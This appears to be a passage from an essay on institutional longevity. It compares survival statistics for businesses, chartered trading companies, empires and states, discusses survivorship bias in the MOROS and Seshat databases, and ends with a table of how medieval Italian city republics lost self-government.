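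National figures also show the closure rate falling as businesses age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) tracks 569,419 establishments. About a fifth closed in the first year, and an average of about 6.5 per cent of those remaining closed each year over the next 22 years, leaving 102,360 in 2017. Sherwood News (2025), using the same agency's data on establishments that opened from 1994 onwards, reports that about a third survive ten years, a fifth twenty years and 13 per cent thirty years. These rounded figures imply that about 5 per cent close each year in the second decade and 4 per cent in the third.

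Britain's numbers are lower. The Office for National Statistics found that 38.4 per cent of British businesses born in 2019 were still active in 2024, a loss of about 17 per cent a year. Over the same period, between 10 and 12 per cent of all active businesses died each year, a lower rate because it includes older, safer businesses. Ingham (2026), in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*, reports that the death rate among all businesses fell to 9.4 per cent in 2025, the lowest since 2006.

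None of these statistics counts only failures. An American establishment is usually a single site, so the agency records a death when a chain shuts one branch. A British business counts as dead when it deregisters for tax. The Office for National Statistics attributes the very low five-year survival rate in the West Midlands, 30.6 per cent, largely to a burst of multiple registrations at the same address.

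Researchers have disagreed for decades about how age affects a firm's risk of dying, and Daepp and colleagues review the rival theories. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 for a "liability of newness", meaning that young organisations die more often because their members are still learning their jobs and customers do not yet trust them. Brüderl and Schüssler studied West German businesses and found a "liability of adolescence", in which starting capital protects a new firm for a while and the risk peaks once the money has run down. Others hold that old firms are more fragile, either because they accumulate rules and stale relationships or because they adapt too closely to a market that then changes. The economist Alex Coad thinks all these effects are small departures from a risk that stays roughly constant with age.

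Much of the disagreement comes from measuring company lifespans from different starting points. Register data begin when a business opens, so they include firms that never found customers. Daepp and colleagues measure from when a company lists on a stock exchange. By then the weakest firms have gone and the rest have usually just raised money from investors, so the early years look safe. Both results can be right, but the register is the better guide for a new institution.

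Young businesses are also easy to overlook. Grimoldby (2026), in *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments*, gives US figures for March 2025. Establishments that had opened before March 1993 made up 14 per cent of the total but employed 38 per cent of private-sector workers, while those less than a year old made up 11 per cent and employed 3 per cent. Someone who judged businesses by where their friends work would therefore greatly overestimate the share that are old.

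### Firms older than two centuries

At a constant hazard of 0.058 a year, about 3 companies in 1,000 would reach their hundredth year, about 9 in a million would reach their two hundredth, and fewer than one in a trillion trillion would reach their thousandth. Yet a few firms have lasted that long. By tradition, the Japanese hot-spring inn Keiunkan was founded in 705 and another inn, Hōshi, in 718. Even if these dates are wrong by a century or two, the constant-hazard formula badly underestimates the chance of surviving this long.

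Daepp and colleagues noticed this conflict and tried the extrapolation themselves, with a yearly hazard of about 0.1, close to the estimate they had obtained by leaving out the companies still alive. They calculated that if 100 million companies in the world followed this pattern, about 4,500 would be over 100 years old and none over 200. With a hazard of 0.058, about 300,000 would be over 100 and some 900 over 200. A modest change in the hazard, well within the range given by the paper's own methods, thus multiplies the number of companies over 100 by dozens and the number over 200 by thousands. Sixty years of data cannot fix the rate precisely enough for predictions about centuries. The researchers also found that their curves fitted well only if they included a constant for the companies still alive at the end, and took this as a hint that very long lives are more common than a constant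 hazard allows.

In his talk, Rose cites a survey of 5,500 companies over 200 years old, of which 3,100 were Japanese and 90 per cent had 300 employees or fewer. He names no source, but the first two numbers are close to those the Bank of Korea published in 2008. The bank found 5,586 companies over 200 years old in 41 countries, including 3,146 in Japan and 837 in Germany. Accounts of its report give the figure of roughly 90 per cent for companies over 100 years old, so Rose seems to have applied it to the wrong group, though it may well be true of the older companies too. Japan's lead is probably real, though Japanese credit-research companies also catalogue old businesses with unusual care.

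The list lacks a denominator, since no register exists of the Japanese businesses that had opened by about 1808. If every one of them had faced a hazard of 0.058, about 340 million would have had to open for 3,146 to be left after 200 years. Japan had roughly 30 million people at the time. The survivors must therefore have faced a much lower hazard for much of their lives, most likely because they belonged to a sturdier minority, as in the mixture of frail and sturdy institutions described earlier.

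How much lower depends on how many businesses had opened by then, and that number is missing. If a million inns, shops and workshops had opened, 3 in 1,000 survived, and the average hazard was just under 3 per cent a year. If only 100,000 had opened, about 3 in 100 survived, and the average hazard was about 1.7 per cent a year. Even in the second case, 97 per cent of the businesses failed to last, so visitors today don't see them.

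The typical survivor is also an odd model for a government. It is a small family business with a few dozen staff. Rose reports that of 1,000 companies over 300 years old, 23 per cent make or sell alcohol. A brewery does not have to keep order, defend a border or persuade strangers to obey it, so it can last for centuries while the state around it collapses and another takes its place.

### What happened to the companies in the management books

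In the best-selling business book *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman drew lessons from 43 American companies with strong records. Two years later, *BusinessWeek* reported that about a third of them had run into trouble. Wang Laboratories went bankrupt in 1992 and Eastman Kodak in 2012. Compaq, a younger rival, bought Digital Equipment Corporation in 1998, and Hewlett-Packard, another of the 43, later bought Compaq. Reeves and Pueschel use these takeovers to show how young companies displace established ones and how the surviving large companies respond.

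In 1987 the investment manager Michelle Clayman compared Peters and Waterman's "excellent" companies with a group that had scored worst on the financial measures they had used to define excellence. Over the five years from 1981, shares in the "unexcellent" companies beat shares in the excellent ones by more than ten percentage points a year. Part of the reason is that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Investors had also overpaid for shares in the successful companies and undervalued the unsuccessful ones.

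*Built to Last* (1994), by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, had a better design. Collins and Porras asked chief executives to name visionary companies, chose 18, and matched each with a less admired company from the same era and a similar industry. General Electric, for example, was paired with Westinghouse. This partly guards against Rose's problem, because a trait that both companies share cannot explain the difference between them. But nearly all the matched companies had also survived for decades, so the comparison could show why one survivor did better than another but little about why companies die.

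The 18 companies that Collins and Porras chose have since disappointed investors, and fewer than half beat the American stock market in the decade after the study's data ended. Their survival record is better. At an annual hazard of 0.058, only about three would still have been listed in some form three decades later, but nearly all were. Citicorp merged into Citigroup in 1998, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard split themselves up, and the Nordstrom family and a Mexican partner took the department-store chain Nordstrom private in 2025. This record supports Collins and Porras's choice of companies, though perhaps not their theory. The companies were very large and on average almost a century old when Collins and Porras wrote, so someone who simply chose big old American corporations might have predicted survival as well as they did.

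### Two old companies that ended recently

Until 2006, people usually named Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm of temple builders, as the oldest company in the world. By tradition, a carpenter from the Korean kingdom of Baekje founded it in 578 to build the temple of Shitennō-ji in Osaka, and 40 generations of the Kongō family ran it. When there was no suitable son, a son-in-law could take the family name and take over the business. The company borrowed to buy land during the property boom of the 1980s, and after prices collapsed it could not repay its debts from temple work. In January 2006 the Takamatsu construction group took over the business.

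The old company went into liquidation, but a subsidiary of Takamatsu still builds temples under the Kongō Gumi name. A list of old companies can therefore include it as almost 1,450 years old, while Compustat would record an acquisition under its rules. The family's control ended after some 1,428 years, but the company's purpose has so far survived. Before 2006 the company would have been an ideal example of an institution that had solved the problem of succession. It had solved that problem, but it failed because of a bad investment.

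The Hudson's Bay Company followed a different order, giving up government long before it stopped trading. Charles II chartered it in 1670, giving it a trading monopoly and nominal ownership of all the land that drains into Hudson Bay, more than a third of what is now Canada. It bought furs from Indigenous trappers, and its officials ran what government there was around its posts. In 1870 it gave up the territory to Canada in return for £300,000 and some of the land. It gradually became a chain of department stores, and sold its fur-auction business in 1987. In March 2025 it sought protection from its creditors, and it had closed all its stores by the beginning of June. Another retailer, Canadian Tire, bought its name and the striped pattern of its blankets.

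In 2024, a writer could truthfully have cited the Hudson's Bay Company as a 354-year-old company that had once governed, although it had governed nobody since 1870.

### Companies that ruled

Several European states chartered companies to trade abroad and allowed them to build forts, raise armies, sign treaties and try criminals. Elizabeth I chartered the most famous, the English East India Company, on the last day of 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1698 Parliament allowed a rival company to form, and the two merged in 1709, so a strict register would have recorded the end of one company by then. The merged company became a major territorial power in 1765, when the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Its early rule was disastrous. A famine a few years later killed a large part of the population while the company's agents kept collecting revenue.

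The East India Company lost its commercial purpose before it lost its power. Parliament abolished its Indian trading monopoly in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether from 1834, after which its only business was to govern India. The Crown took over that task in 1858, following the great rebellion of the previous year, and Parliament dissolved what remained of the company in 1874. One could also date its loss of power to 1784, when a board of government ministers in London began supervising its political decisions, though its directors kept their titles and patronage. That looks like capture by the government, 19 years after the company acquired Bengal.

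In 1602 the Dutch parliament merged several competing trading firms into the Dutch East India Company and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. From 1619 the company ruled from Batavia, now Jakarta, and in 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands for their nutmeg, killing or driving out most of the people who lived there. War with Britain in the 1780s left it deep in debt. In 1795 French troops and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the Dutch Republic, in the same series of wars that ended the Venetian Republic two years later. British ships then cut off most of the company's trade. The new Dutch government dismissed the company's directors in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

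Far fewer people remember the Company of Scotland, which the Scottish Parliament chartered in 1695. It raised a substantial share of the country's available money to found a trading colony at Darien, on the coast of Panama. The first settlers landed in November 1698 and fled the following June, after disease and hunger had killed many of them. A second expedition surrendered to Spanish forces in 1700. The 1707 treaty of union with England dissolved the company and compensated its shareholders.

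The Royal Niger Company and the Imperial British East Africa Company were part of a late revival of company rule. The Niger company received its charter in 1886 and governed much of what is now Nigeria until the British government bought it out at the end of 1899. It kept trading in palm oil as the Niger Company until the soap maker Lever Brothers bought it in 1920. The East Africa company, chartered in 1888, never made enough money to pay for governing what are now Kenya and Uganda, and it sold its rights to the government in 1895.

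| Company | Charter | Original purpose ended | Rule over territory ended | Company ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English East India Company | 1600 | 1834 | 1858 | 1874 |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | about 1795 | 1796 | 1799 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | 1987 | 1870 | 2025 (stores closed) |
| Company of Scotland | 1695 | 1707 | 1700 | 1707 |
| Royal Niger Company | 1886 | outlived the company | 1899 | 1920 (bought) |
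| Imperial British East Africa Company | 1888 | 1895 | 1895 | 1895 |

An average calculated from this table would be misleading, since the table mixes companies chosen for their fame with companies chosen because they ended early. The four companies that Britain chartered in the 1880s to govern territory come closer to a proper cohort. The East Africa company ruled for 7 years and the Niger company for 13. The British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, ruled what became Southern Rhodesia until 1923, and the British North Borneo Company, chartered in 1881, kept its territory until 1946, apart from the Japanese occupation. The median term was about 24 years. Four cases are too few for a reliable hazard rate, but they are the complete set, and a reader who knew only the English East India Company would have guessed a much longer term.

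The Company of Scotland lost its colony to disease and a Spanish siege. The other five companies in the table lost power to their home governments, which had granted them the right to rule or inherited that arrangement, and could end it when a company ran out of money or became an embarrassment. None of the six lost its territory because a chairman died. Boards routinely replaced their members, and shares passed to heirs or buyers.

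## Databases of states and empires

States have no equivalent of a company register, so researchers studying how long they last compile their own lists from atlases, encyclopaedias and specialist histories, which mostly describe large or long-lived states. The average lifespans in these lists are fairly similar, at two to three centuries. Researchers disagree about whether states grow more fragile as they age, and the answer depends partly on states that nobody recorded.

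### Empires measured on maps

In the 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured how much land the world's empires had held at different dates. He traced their borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, which measures the area inside an outline, and plotted area against time. To get lifespans from these curves, he counted an empire as finished once a breakdown had lasted more than 30 per cent as long as the empire had lasted before it (Taagepera, 1978, *Size and Duration of Empires Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*). Under this working rule, which he admits is rather arbitrary, a ten-year-old empire can lapse for three years and a thousand-year-old one for three centuries. In his overview of the project, *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978), he also gives the benefit of the doubt to "the larger or more durable entity". Both choices lengthen the recorded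 lifespans of empires that were already old.

Even with a rule, Taagepera had to use judgement. The Hyksos, invaders with a base in Syria, held Egypt from about 1650 to 1570 BC. He notes that if they assimilated quickly, the Egyptian Middle and New Empires could count as a single empire of record length. He treated the two empires as separate because some Hyksos power seems to have stayed outside Egypt. By his own dates, the Middle Empire had lasted about 400 years when the Hyksos interrupted it, so the 30 per cent rule, counted from the conquest, would have joined the two.

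Taagepera included every large entity for which he had enough information, but many others are missing from his tables. He writes that historians know of many more Mesopotamian city-states, but he lacked figures for their areas. His table for China ends in 600 BC with a note that the country then contained about 100 states, yet it covers only the declining central dynasty.

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analyzed the lifespans of 41 of Taagepera's empires, dating from between 3000 BC and AD 600. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that the lifespans followed the curve that a constant hazard rate produces, with a mean of 220 years. The 220-year figure used earlier for the imaginary republics comes from this study.

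Arbesman's 41 cases are too few to estimate the mean lifespan very precisely. If lifespans follow an exponential distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 165 to 310 years. With a mean of 165 years, the chance that at least one of 200 identical republics lasts a thousand years is about 37 per cent. With a mean of 310 years, it is almost certain. The data therefore do not show whether a republic as long-lived as Venice needs a special explanation.

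### A larger list, with Venice on it

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires, using a database economists compiled to study trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years, and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected under a constant hazard with that mean. A standard statistical test also found no significant departure from the constant-hazard curve, though Ciliberti points out that this does not prove the curve is right. The test was also less likely to reject the curve because he estimated its mean from the same data. He did not try a curve in which the risk changes with age.

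The Republic of Venice is one of the five longest-lived entries on this list, along with the Roman and Byzantine Empires, the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, and Elam in what is now Iran. All five lasted more than a thousand years. If all 168 empires were equally sturdy and lasted 298 years on average, about six should last that long. The number of empires that lasted as long as Venice is therefore roughly what chance would produce, although a sturdy minority could also have produced it.

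The spread of the lifespans gives some evidence about that minority. When a group mixes frail and sturdy members, each with a constant hazard, the standard deviation of their lifespans is larger than the mean. In the earlier example, where a tenth of institutions were sturdy, the mean is 95 years and the standard deviation is 213. Ciliberti's empires have a standard deviation of 310 years, barely above their mean, so they show little sign of such a mixture. However, leaving many short-lived empires off the list would reduce the spread and could hide a mixture.

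Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size over its life by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, an empire was still about its usual size when it ended. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until the end, so an observer could not have foreseen the end from their borders. Longer-lived empires typically shrank noticeably before they ended.

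### Risk that rises for two centuries

A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023), reached a different conclusion about age. It used methods from medical research on how death rates change with age to analyse 324 states from the MOROS database, whose construction Kemp led, and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank maintained by archaeologists and historians. In both databases, the risk of a state ending rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), said that new states had "some benefit of youth".

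The early loss of frail states cannot explain the rising hazard, because it would lower the hazard for the group. Either states become more fragile as they age, or the databases lack many of the states that died young. The plateau after 200 years is harder to interpret, because individual states could keep growing more fragile while the loss of the frailest held the average hazard steady.

Several checks support the researchers' finding. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they found a similar pattern in premodern Europe, the early Americas and China. Kemp writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also used both early and late dates where historians disagree. The Byzantine Empire,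 for example, might have ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, when crusaders sacked the city in 1204, or even with its large losses of territory in the seventh century.

Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, told the university's magazine that constitutional form made very little difference to a state's chances of survival. This suggests that copying a durable constitution would do little to help a state last. But MOROS excludes city-states, which included many premodern republics, so it is a poor test of Venice's constitution in particular.

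According to the same article, Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the team stopped at 1800, partly because more recent states still exist. Such a cut-off can cause the problem that Daepp and colleagues had when they dropped companies that were still trading. If the team included only states that had ended by 1800, a state founded in 1600 could enter the data only if it ended within 200 years.

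The researchers do not know why older states would be more fragile. Their possible explanations include environmental damage, growing inequality, and elites that take more and more from everyone else. Kemp also cites evidence that two groups of early farmers, in Neolithic Europe and in the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on a list of lifespans. But neither group was a state, and slow recovery is a useful sign of ageing only if it was less common in periods that did not end in collapse.

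### States too brief to leave a record

The physicist Tobias Wand offered another explanation for the rise in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024). He considers what the databases would look like if states did not age but historians had missed many of the brief ones. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or scholars may have classed it as a revolt or an interlude, as they might the eleven years of the English Commonwealth.

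Seshat also leaves out most very short-lived states, unless someone adds them deliberately, because its compilers mostly sampled at intervals of 100 years. A state that lasted 20 years has only a one in five chance of having existed on a sampling date, compared with three in five for a state that lasted 60 years. The visitor's count in the earlier example over-represented long-lived guilds for the same reason.

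Wand starts from a constant hazard, which he writes as λs. Under it, the number of states that last t years is proportional to

exp(−λs·t)

This curve predicts many more short-lived states than either database contains. He then assumes that the chance of a state getting into the database depends on how long it lasted:

1 − exp(−λp·t)

The chance is close to zero for a state that fell at once and approaches certainty for one that lasted many centuries. The constant λp sets how quickly it rises. Multiplying the two expressions gives the pattern of lifespans that historians would see:

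exp(−λs·t) − exp(−(λp + λs)·t)

Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose states last 150 years on average, with a constant hazard of 0.67 per cent a year, and let λp be 0.01. Then 40 per cent of all states never enter the records, and those that do have a mean lifespan of 210 years. Someone who calculated hazard rates from the records would get these results:

| Age in years | Chance that a state ending at this age is on record | Yearly hazard calculated from the records |
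| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.49% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.61% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.65% |

The calculated hazard rises for about two centuries and then levels off, although no state in the example grew more fragile.

Wand fitted his curve to the real data and compared it with the ageing curve of Scheffer and colleagues using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better. For MOROS, the ageing curve scored only about 1.1 lower. Both curves have the same number of adjustable parameters, so this gap means the data are about 1.7 times as probable under ageing as under Wand's model, which is very weak evidence for ageing. The gap was somewhat larger for Seshat, though Wand considers his model reasonably accurate there too.

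He says that his article "is not supposed to falsify" the study's findings, and he has not measured how many states are missing. He chose the recording curve for its simplicity, and suggests that a steeper one might be more realistic because a long-lived state also had more time to appear in its neighbours' records. Scheffer and colleagues had acknowledged a bias against areas with poorly documented states. In the BBC article, Kemp explains at length two limits of the study, the variety of ways a state can end and the disputes over dates, but not the possibility that brief states are missing.

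Comparing places with good and bad records could help separate the explanations. If missing states cause the apparent ageing, it should be weaker where chroniclers recorded even brief reigns and kingdoms. The similar pattern across regions counts somewhat against Wand's explanation, though judging how much would require estimates for each region. On the other side, Scheffer's example of states dying young was China in turbulent times. This may be because China had unusually many brief states or because its historians were unusually diligent.

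Ciliberti's results fit Wand's explanation fairly well. His list includes recent, well-documented failures such as the First Mexican Empire and the Third Reich, and its lifespans are compatible with no ageing. But the list differs from MOROS in many other ways, and he did not test the ageing curve on it, so the question is still open. The two explanations differ most over a state's first decades, the period in which any new government, human or AI, would begin. Ageing would make a young state unusually safe, while Wand's model would give it the same risk as an old one.

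If many short-lived states are missing from the records, the published averages overstate how long a newly founded state is likely to last. In the invented example, the recorded mean is 210 years but the true mean is 150, and the recorded share of states reaching a thousand years is two-thirds higher than the true share.

### What MOROS counts as an end

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a database of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. Kemp and an assistant built it by combining Taagepera's surveys, Seshat, an encyclopaedia of empires and a modern list of sovereign states, and then checked most of the entries against other literature. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that takes resources from the people of a territory by force and imposes rules on them.

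Kemp defines an ending loosely, as a date when a state's form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. He sets no numerical threshold and uses dates that experts in each field generally accept. Some endings are complete collapses, with the loss of government and much else. Others are changes of constitution, such as the one from Roman Republic to Roman Empire, or only changes of ruling family. He lists China's dynasties separately because historians conventionally divide Chinese history that way, and he marks the cases in which a warlord or a coup merely replaced the people at the top.

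How a database defines continuity affects how it records successions. If a general overthrows the late emperor's son but keeps the ministries running, a database that counts dynasties records the end of a state, while one that tracks institutions does not. Kemp considers stricter coding of continuity the most pressing improvement, and he would also like to separate real collapses from mere changes of elite.

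How a dataset is coded can also affect the apparent hazard. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power law, which normally implies that the hazard falls with age. Researchers using different lists and definitions of an ending have therefore reported constant, rising and falling hazards for premodern states.

MOROS leaves out city-states because Kemp requires continuous rule over a territory larger than a single city. He also requires authority that does not rest on one ruler's charisma and an apparatus that can impose rules, and he considers how much experts agree. The territorial requirement keeps the entries roughly comparable, but it excludes most city republics, the class Venice most obviously belongs to.

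Kemp also lists 30 polities that he left out, either because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain or disputed. They include the Papal States, the Venetian Empire, the Republic of Pisa, and the Teutonic Order, a body of crusading knights that ruled Prussia. He does not say which reason applied to each, but he expects that a future version could include many of them.

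The two most popular precedents for stable rule are both absent from MOROS, the largest database of state lifespans. Anyone who compares Venice's eleven centuries with the MOROS average is therefore using a group of states from which Kemp had already removed Venice. Kemp does not appear to have favored short-lived states, since he also removed Pisa and Teutonic Prussia, which each lasted a few centuries, close to the average. But very old states often have legendary foundations, as Venice does, so a rule against disputed dates may exclude them more often than other states. Elam, one of the two longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list, is also among the 30.

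Restoring these cases would hardly change the average. If the 324 states have a mean lifespan of 200 years, adding Venice and the Papal States at about 1,100 years each and Elam at 2,000 raises it to about 211. The effect on the number of thousand-year states could be much larger because there are so few of them, so an estimate of how often states last a millennium needs to include these cases, even though they are the hardest to date.

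The rule for deciding when a state ended should also be the same for the famous survivors as for other states. MOROS can split Rome at the point when Augustus took power. By that standard, a historian might split Venice around 1300, when the Great Council became largely closed. Venice would then be two states that lasted five or six centuries each, which is still long but far less remarkable. Its full eleven centuries should be compared with lifespans that also ignore changes of regime, and those would be longer than the ones in MOROS.

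The advice people draw from these studies has a similar problem. Tim Lenton, another member of Scheffer's team, told Washington State University that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. In MOROS, a thorough enough reinvention would count as an ending.

### Sovereign states since 1816

Modern records are much better, because diplomats kept track of which states existed. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has used them to study what she calls state death, when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared on average every three years, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's description of her book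 *State Death*.

Fazal says there were about a third as many states in that period as today, or around 65. One death every three years among 65 states is a hazard of roughly 0.5 per cent a year, close to the 0.45 per cent implied by Arbesman's ancient empires. The loss of half the states that existed in 1816 over roughly two centuries implies a slightly lower rate, about 0.35 per cent. Up to 1945, states were apparently not much safer than ancient empires, despite railways, industry and written constitutions.

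*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival. Location was a matter of luck, both for Venice, which had its lagoon, and for Poland, which lay between Austria, Prussia and Russia and ceased to exist as a state in 1795.

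Conquest of whole states became rare after 1945, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990. By Fazal's definition, the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also count as violent state deaths, even though the United States did not want the territory. Most recent endings were peaceful, such as the unification of Germany and the division of Czechoslovakia. Fazal writes that voluntary unions and dissolutions have far outpaced violent deaths, in a passage from her book reproduced in The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022).

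The change is too large to be ordinary luck. Since 1945, states have existed for a combined total of over 11,000 years. At the ancient rate, about 50 of them should have ended. The violent cases just mentioned number only four, even counting Kuwait. But a single war between great powers can destroy many states at once, as the Second World War did, so the eighty years since 1945 are closer to a single lucky or well-managed period than to a large sample of independent trials.

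Whether the low rate will last depends on what caused it. Fazal attributes it mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then enforced, though she also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, accepts that attempts to take entire states declined but finds that attempts to seize parts of them remained common. Governments now tend to seize small, thinly populated and undefended areas, hoping to avoid war. Altman infers that they are avoiding war rather than conquest itself, and that most of the evidence for the norm does not hold up. His later data, as described in New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

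Fazal herself has become more worried. In the opening of an essay in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she describes the norm as crumbling, although she treats Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an outlier because it was an attempt to capture a whole country. If the norm can fail, a forecast for the next two centuries should give some weight to the rate before 1945.

Even the modern lists omit many failures. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also counts what he calls territorial contenders, using data that go back to 1810. These are groups that control territory without recognition from other states, such as Somaliland and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. States tend to gain diplomatic recognition only after their most dangerous early years, so a list of recognised states misses those years. Lemke also finds that stronger states do not last longer.

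In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke applies the wider count to the developing world and finds that state death became less likely after 1945 only for the unrecognised contenders, even though the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in a favourable note on the book, points out that Lemke's definition of state death is unconventional because it includes cases in which a contender replaces a government. Some of the state deaths Lemke counts would be regime changes in Fazal's data.

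The premodern averages therefore cannot be applied to the present without adjustment, mainly for conquest. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of premodern states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from internal pressures, chiefly a growing elite with too few positions to fill, and expanding neighbours annexed the rest. If Arbesman's empires had ended in the same proportions, and annexation then stopped while everything else stayed the same, their mean lifespan would rise from 220 years to about 730.

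Removing one risk would probably not leave everything else the same, because more states would survive long enough to be exposed to the others. In the simulation, the largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all of them eventually collapsed from within. Scheffer thinks modern technology and economic cooperation may make today's states more stable, but he told Resource that it is unclear whether the 200-year pattern applies to them.

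A state protected from conquest can also survive without being able to govern. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend themselves against their neighbours. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army at the frontier. Zaire under Mobutu still counts as a surviving state on a list of state deaths.

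## The republics that Venice outlived

Kemp left city-states out of his database, so comparing Venice with other city-states requires another source. Epstein (2000), in *The rise and fall of Italian city-states*, estimates that up to 300 Italian towns worked as city-states by the end of the twelfth century, though many did not remain so for long. Larger states had absorbed most of the northern ones by about 1400, which gives a half-life of less than 200 years, counting from 1200.

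### From sworn association to city-state

An Italian commune began as a sworn association of townsmen who agreed to follow common rules and accept punishment for breaking them. Its leaders called themselves consuls, after the magistrates of ancient Rome. Most early communes worked alongside the local bishop, who lacked the staff and knowledge to settle merchants' disputes. For a long time, members swore their oath only for a fixed term, after which the association dissolved.

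Epstein distinguishes communes from city-states. A commune ran a town's local affairs and might answer to a king, as most European towns did. A city-state also made its own foreign policy, raised an army, minted coins and could execute criminals. The cities of northern Italy became city-states partly by fighting the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa, who accepted their independence in 1183 after they defeated him at Legnano.

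Historians cannot say exactly when any of these republics began. The medievalist Chris Wickham points out that most of the new city governments did not call themselves communes until the middle of the twelfth century (quoted by michaelgheller in *Wickham, Sleepwalking into a New World*). The starting date given for a republic is usually the date of the first surviving document that mentions consuls or a commune.

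Once they had power, the leading families fought over it, and the cities kept changing their constitutions to stop the fighting. After about 1210 many cities replaced the consuls with a podestà, a professional governor from another town who served for six to twelve months. From 1250 the guilds in some cities added a captain of the people to defend their interests. Epstein sees these reforms as steps towards more centralised government, with rule by a single lord as the last step.

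### How citizens acquired a lord

Recent research, reviewed by Rao (2026) in *Signorie in the Light of 21st-Century Historiography*, has largely overturned the older view that the signoria, or rule by one lord, was the enemy of the commune. Many early lords rose within guild-dominated communes and had popular support. Some repeatedly held ordinary offices, and others held no special office. In Pavia in the 1280s, Manfredo Beccaria headed the organisations of the people, the merchants and the notaries, sometimes several at once. His family then dominated the city almost without a break from 1290 to 1356.

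Citizens often granted the power themselves, as they did in Milan and Bologna, both clear cases of capture. When the Milanese renewed Matteo Visconti's title of captain of the people in 1295, they made him swear to respect their statutes. Romeo Pepoli had dominated Bologna without any formal title, but in 1337 the city acclaimed his son Taddeo as its perpetual governor and let him set the statutes aside.

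Rao places the turning point in the 1330s, when lords who had kept in the background began to rule openly and to found dynasties. A historian can therefore date the end of Milan's republic to 1259, when the della Torre family took control, or to the 1330s.

Citizens who accepted a lord to stop factional fighting then faced a succession problem because, as Epstein notes, a lord's authority was personal and lapsed when he died. When Gian Galeazzo Visconti, duke of Milan, died in 1402, his subject cities tried to break away and Lombardy fell into chaos. After the last Visconti duke died in 1447, leading Milanese declared a republic that lasted less than three years.

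### Eleven republics and their ends

In a table like the one below, the choice of republics matters more than the exact dates. Eight of the republics here are cities that Epstein lists as the first communes, and he chose them for being early, regardless of what happened to them later. Milan, Lucca and Padua also had consuls before 1140, but they are included because historians discuss them so often. Choosing cities for their fame could reintroduce survivorship bias, so Epstein's eight serve as a check.

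The third column gives the year when a lord or another state took control, after which the citizens never again governed themselves for as long as twenty years. The table includes Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, for comparison. The totals exclude it because writers usually mention it for having lasted.

| Republic | Self-government first recorded | Self-government lost | Years | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
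| Cremona | 1078 | 1334 | 256 | Conquest by the Visconti of Milan |
| Pisa | 1081 | about 1370 | about 290 | Capture by the Gambacorta family; Florence took the city in 1406 |
| Milan | 1097 | 1259 | 162 | Capture by the della Torre, then by the Visconti |
| Genoa | 1098 | 1797 | 699 | Overthrow under French pressure; a closed nobility had ruled since 1528 |
| Verona | 1107 | 1237 | 130 | Capture by Ezzelino da Romano, then by the della Scala |
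| Ferrara | after 1115 | 1240 | up to 125 | Capture by the Este |
| Lucca | about 1120 | 1799 | about 680 | Conquest by France; a narrow group of families had ruled since 1556 |
| Bologna | 1123 | 1401 | 278 | Capture by Giovanni Bentivoglio; later mostly under the popes |
| Siena | 1125 | 1555 | 430 | Conquest by Spain and Florence |
| Florence | 1138 | 1434 | 296 | Capture by the Medici, who became dukes in 1532 |
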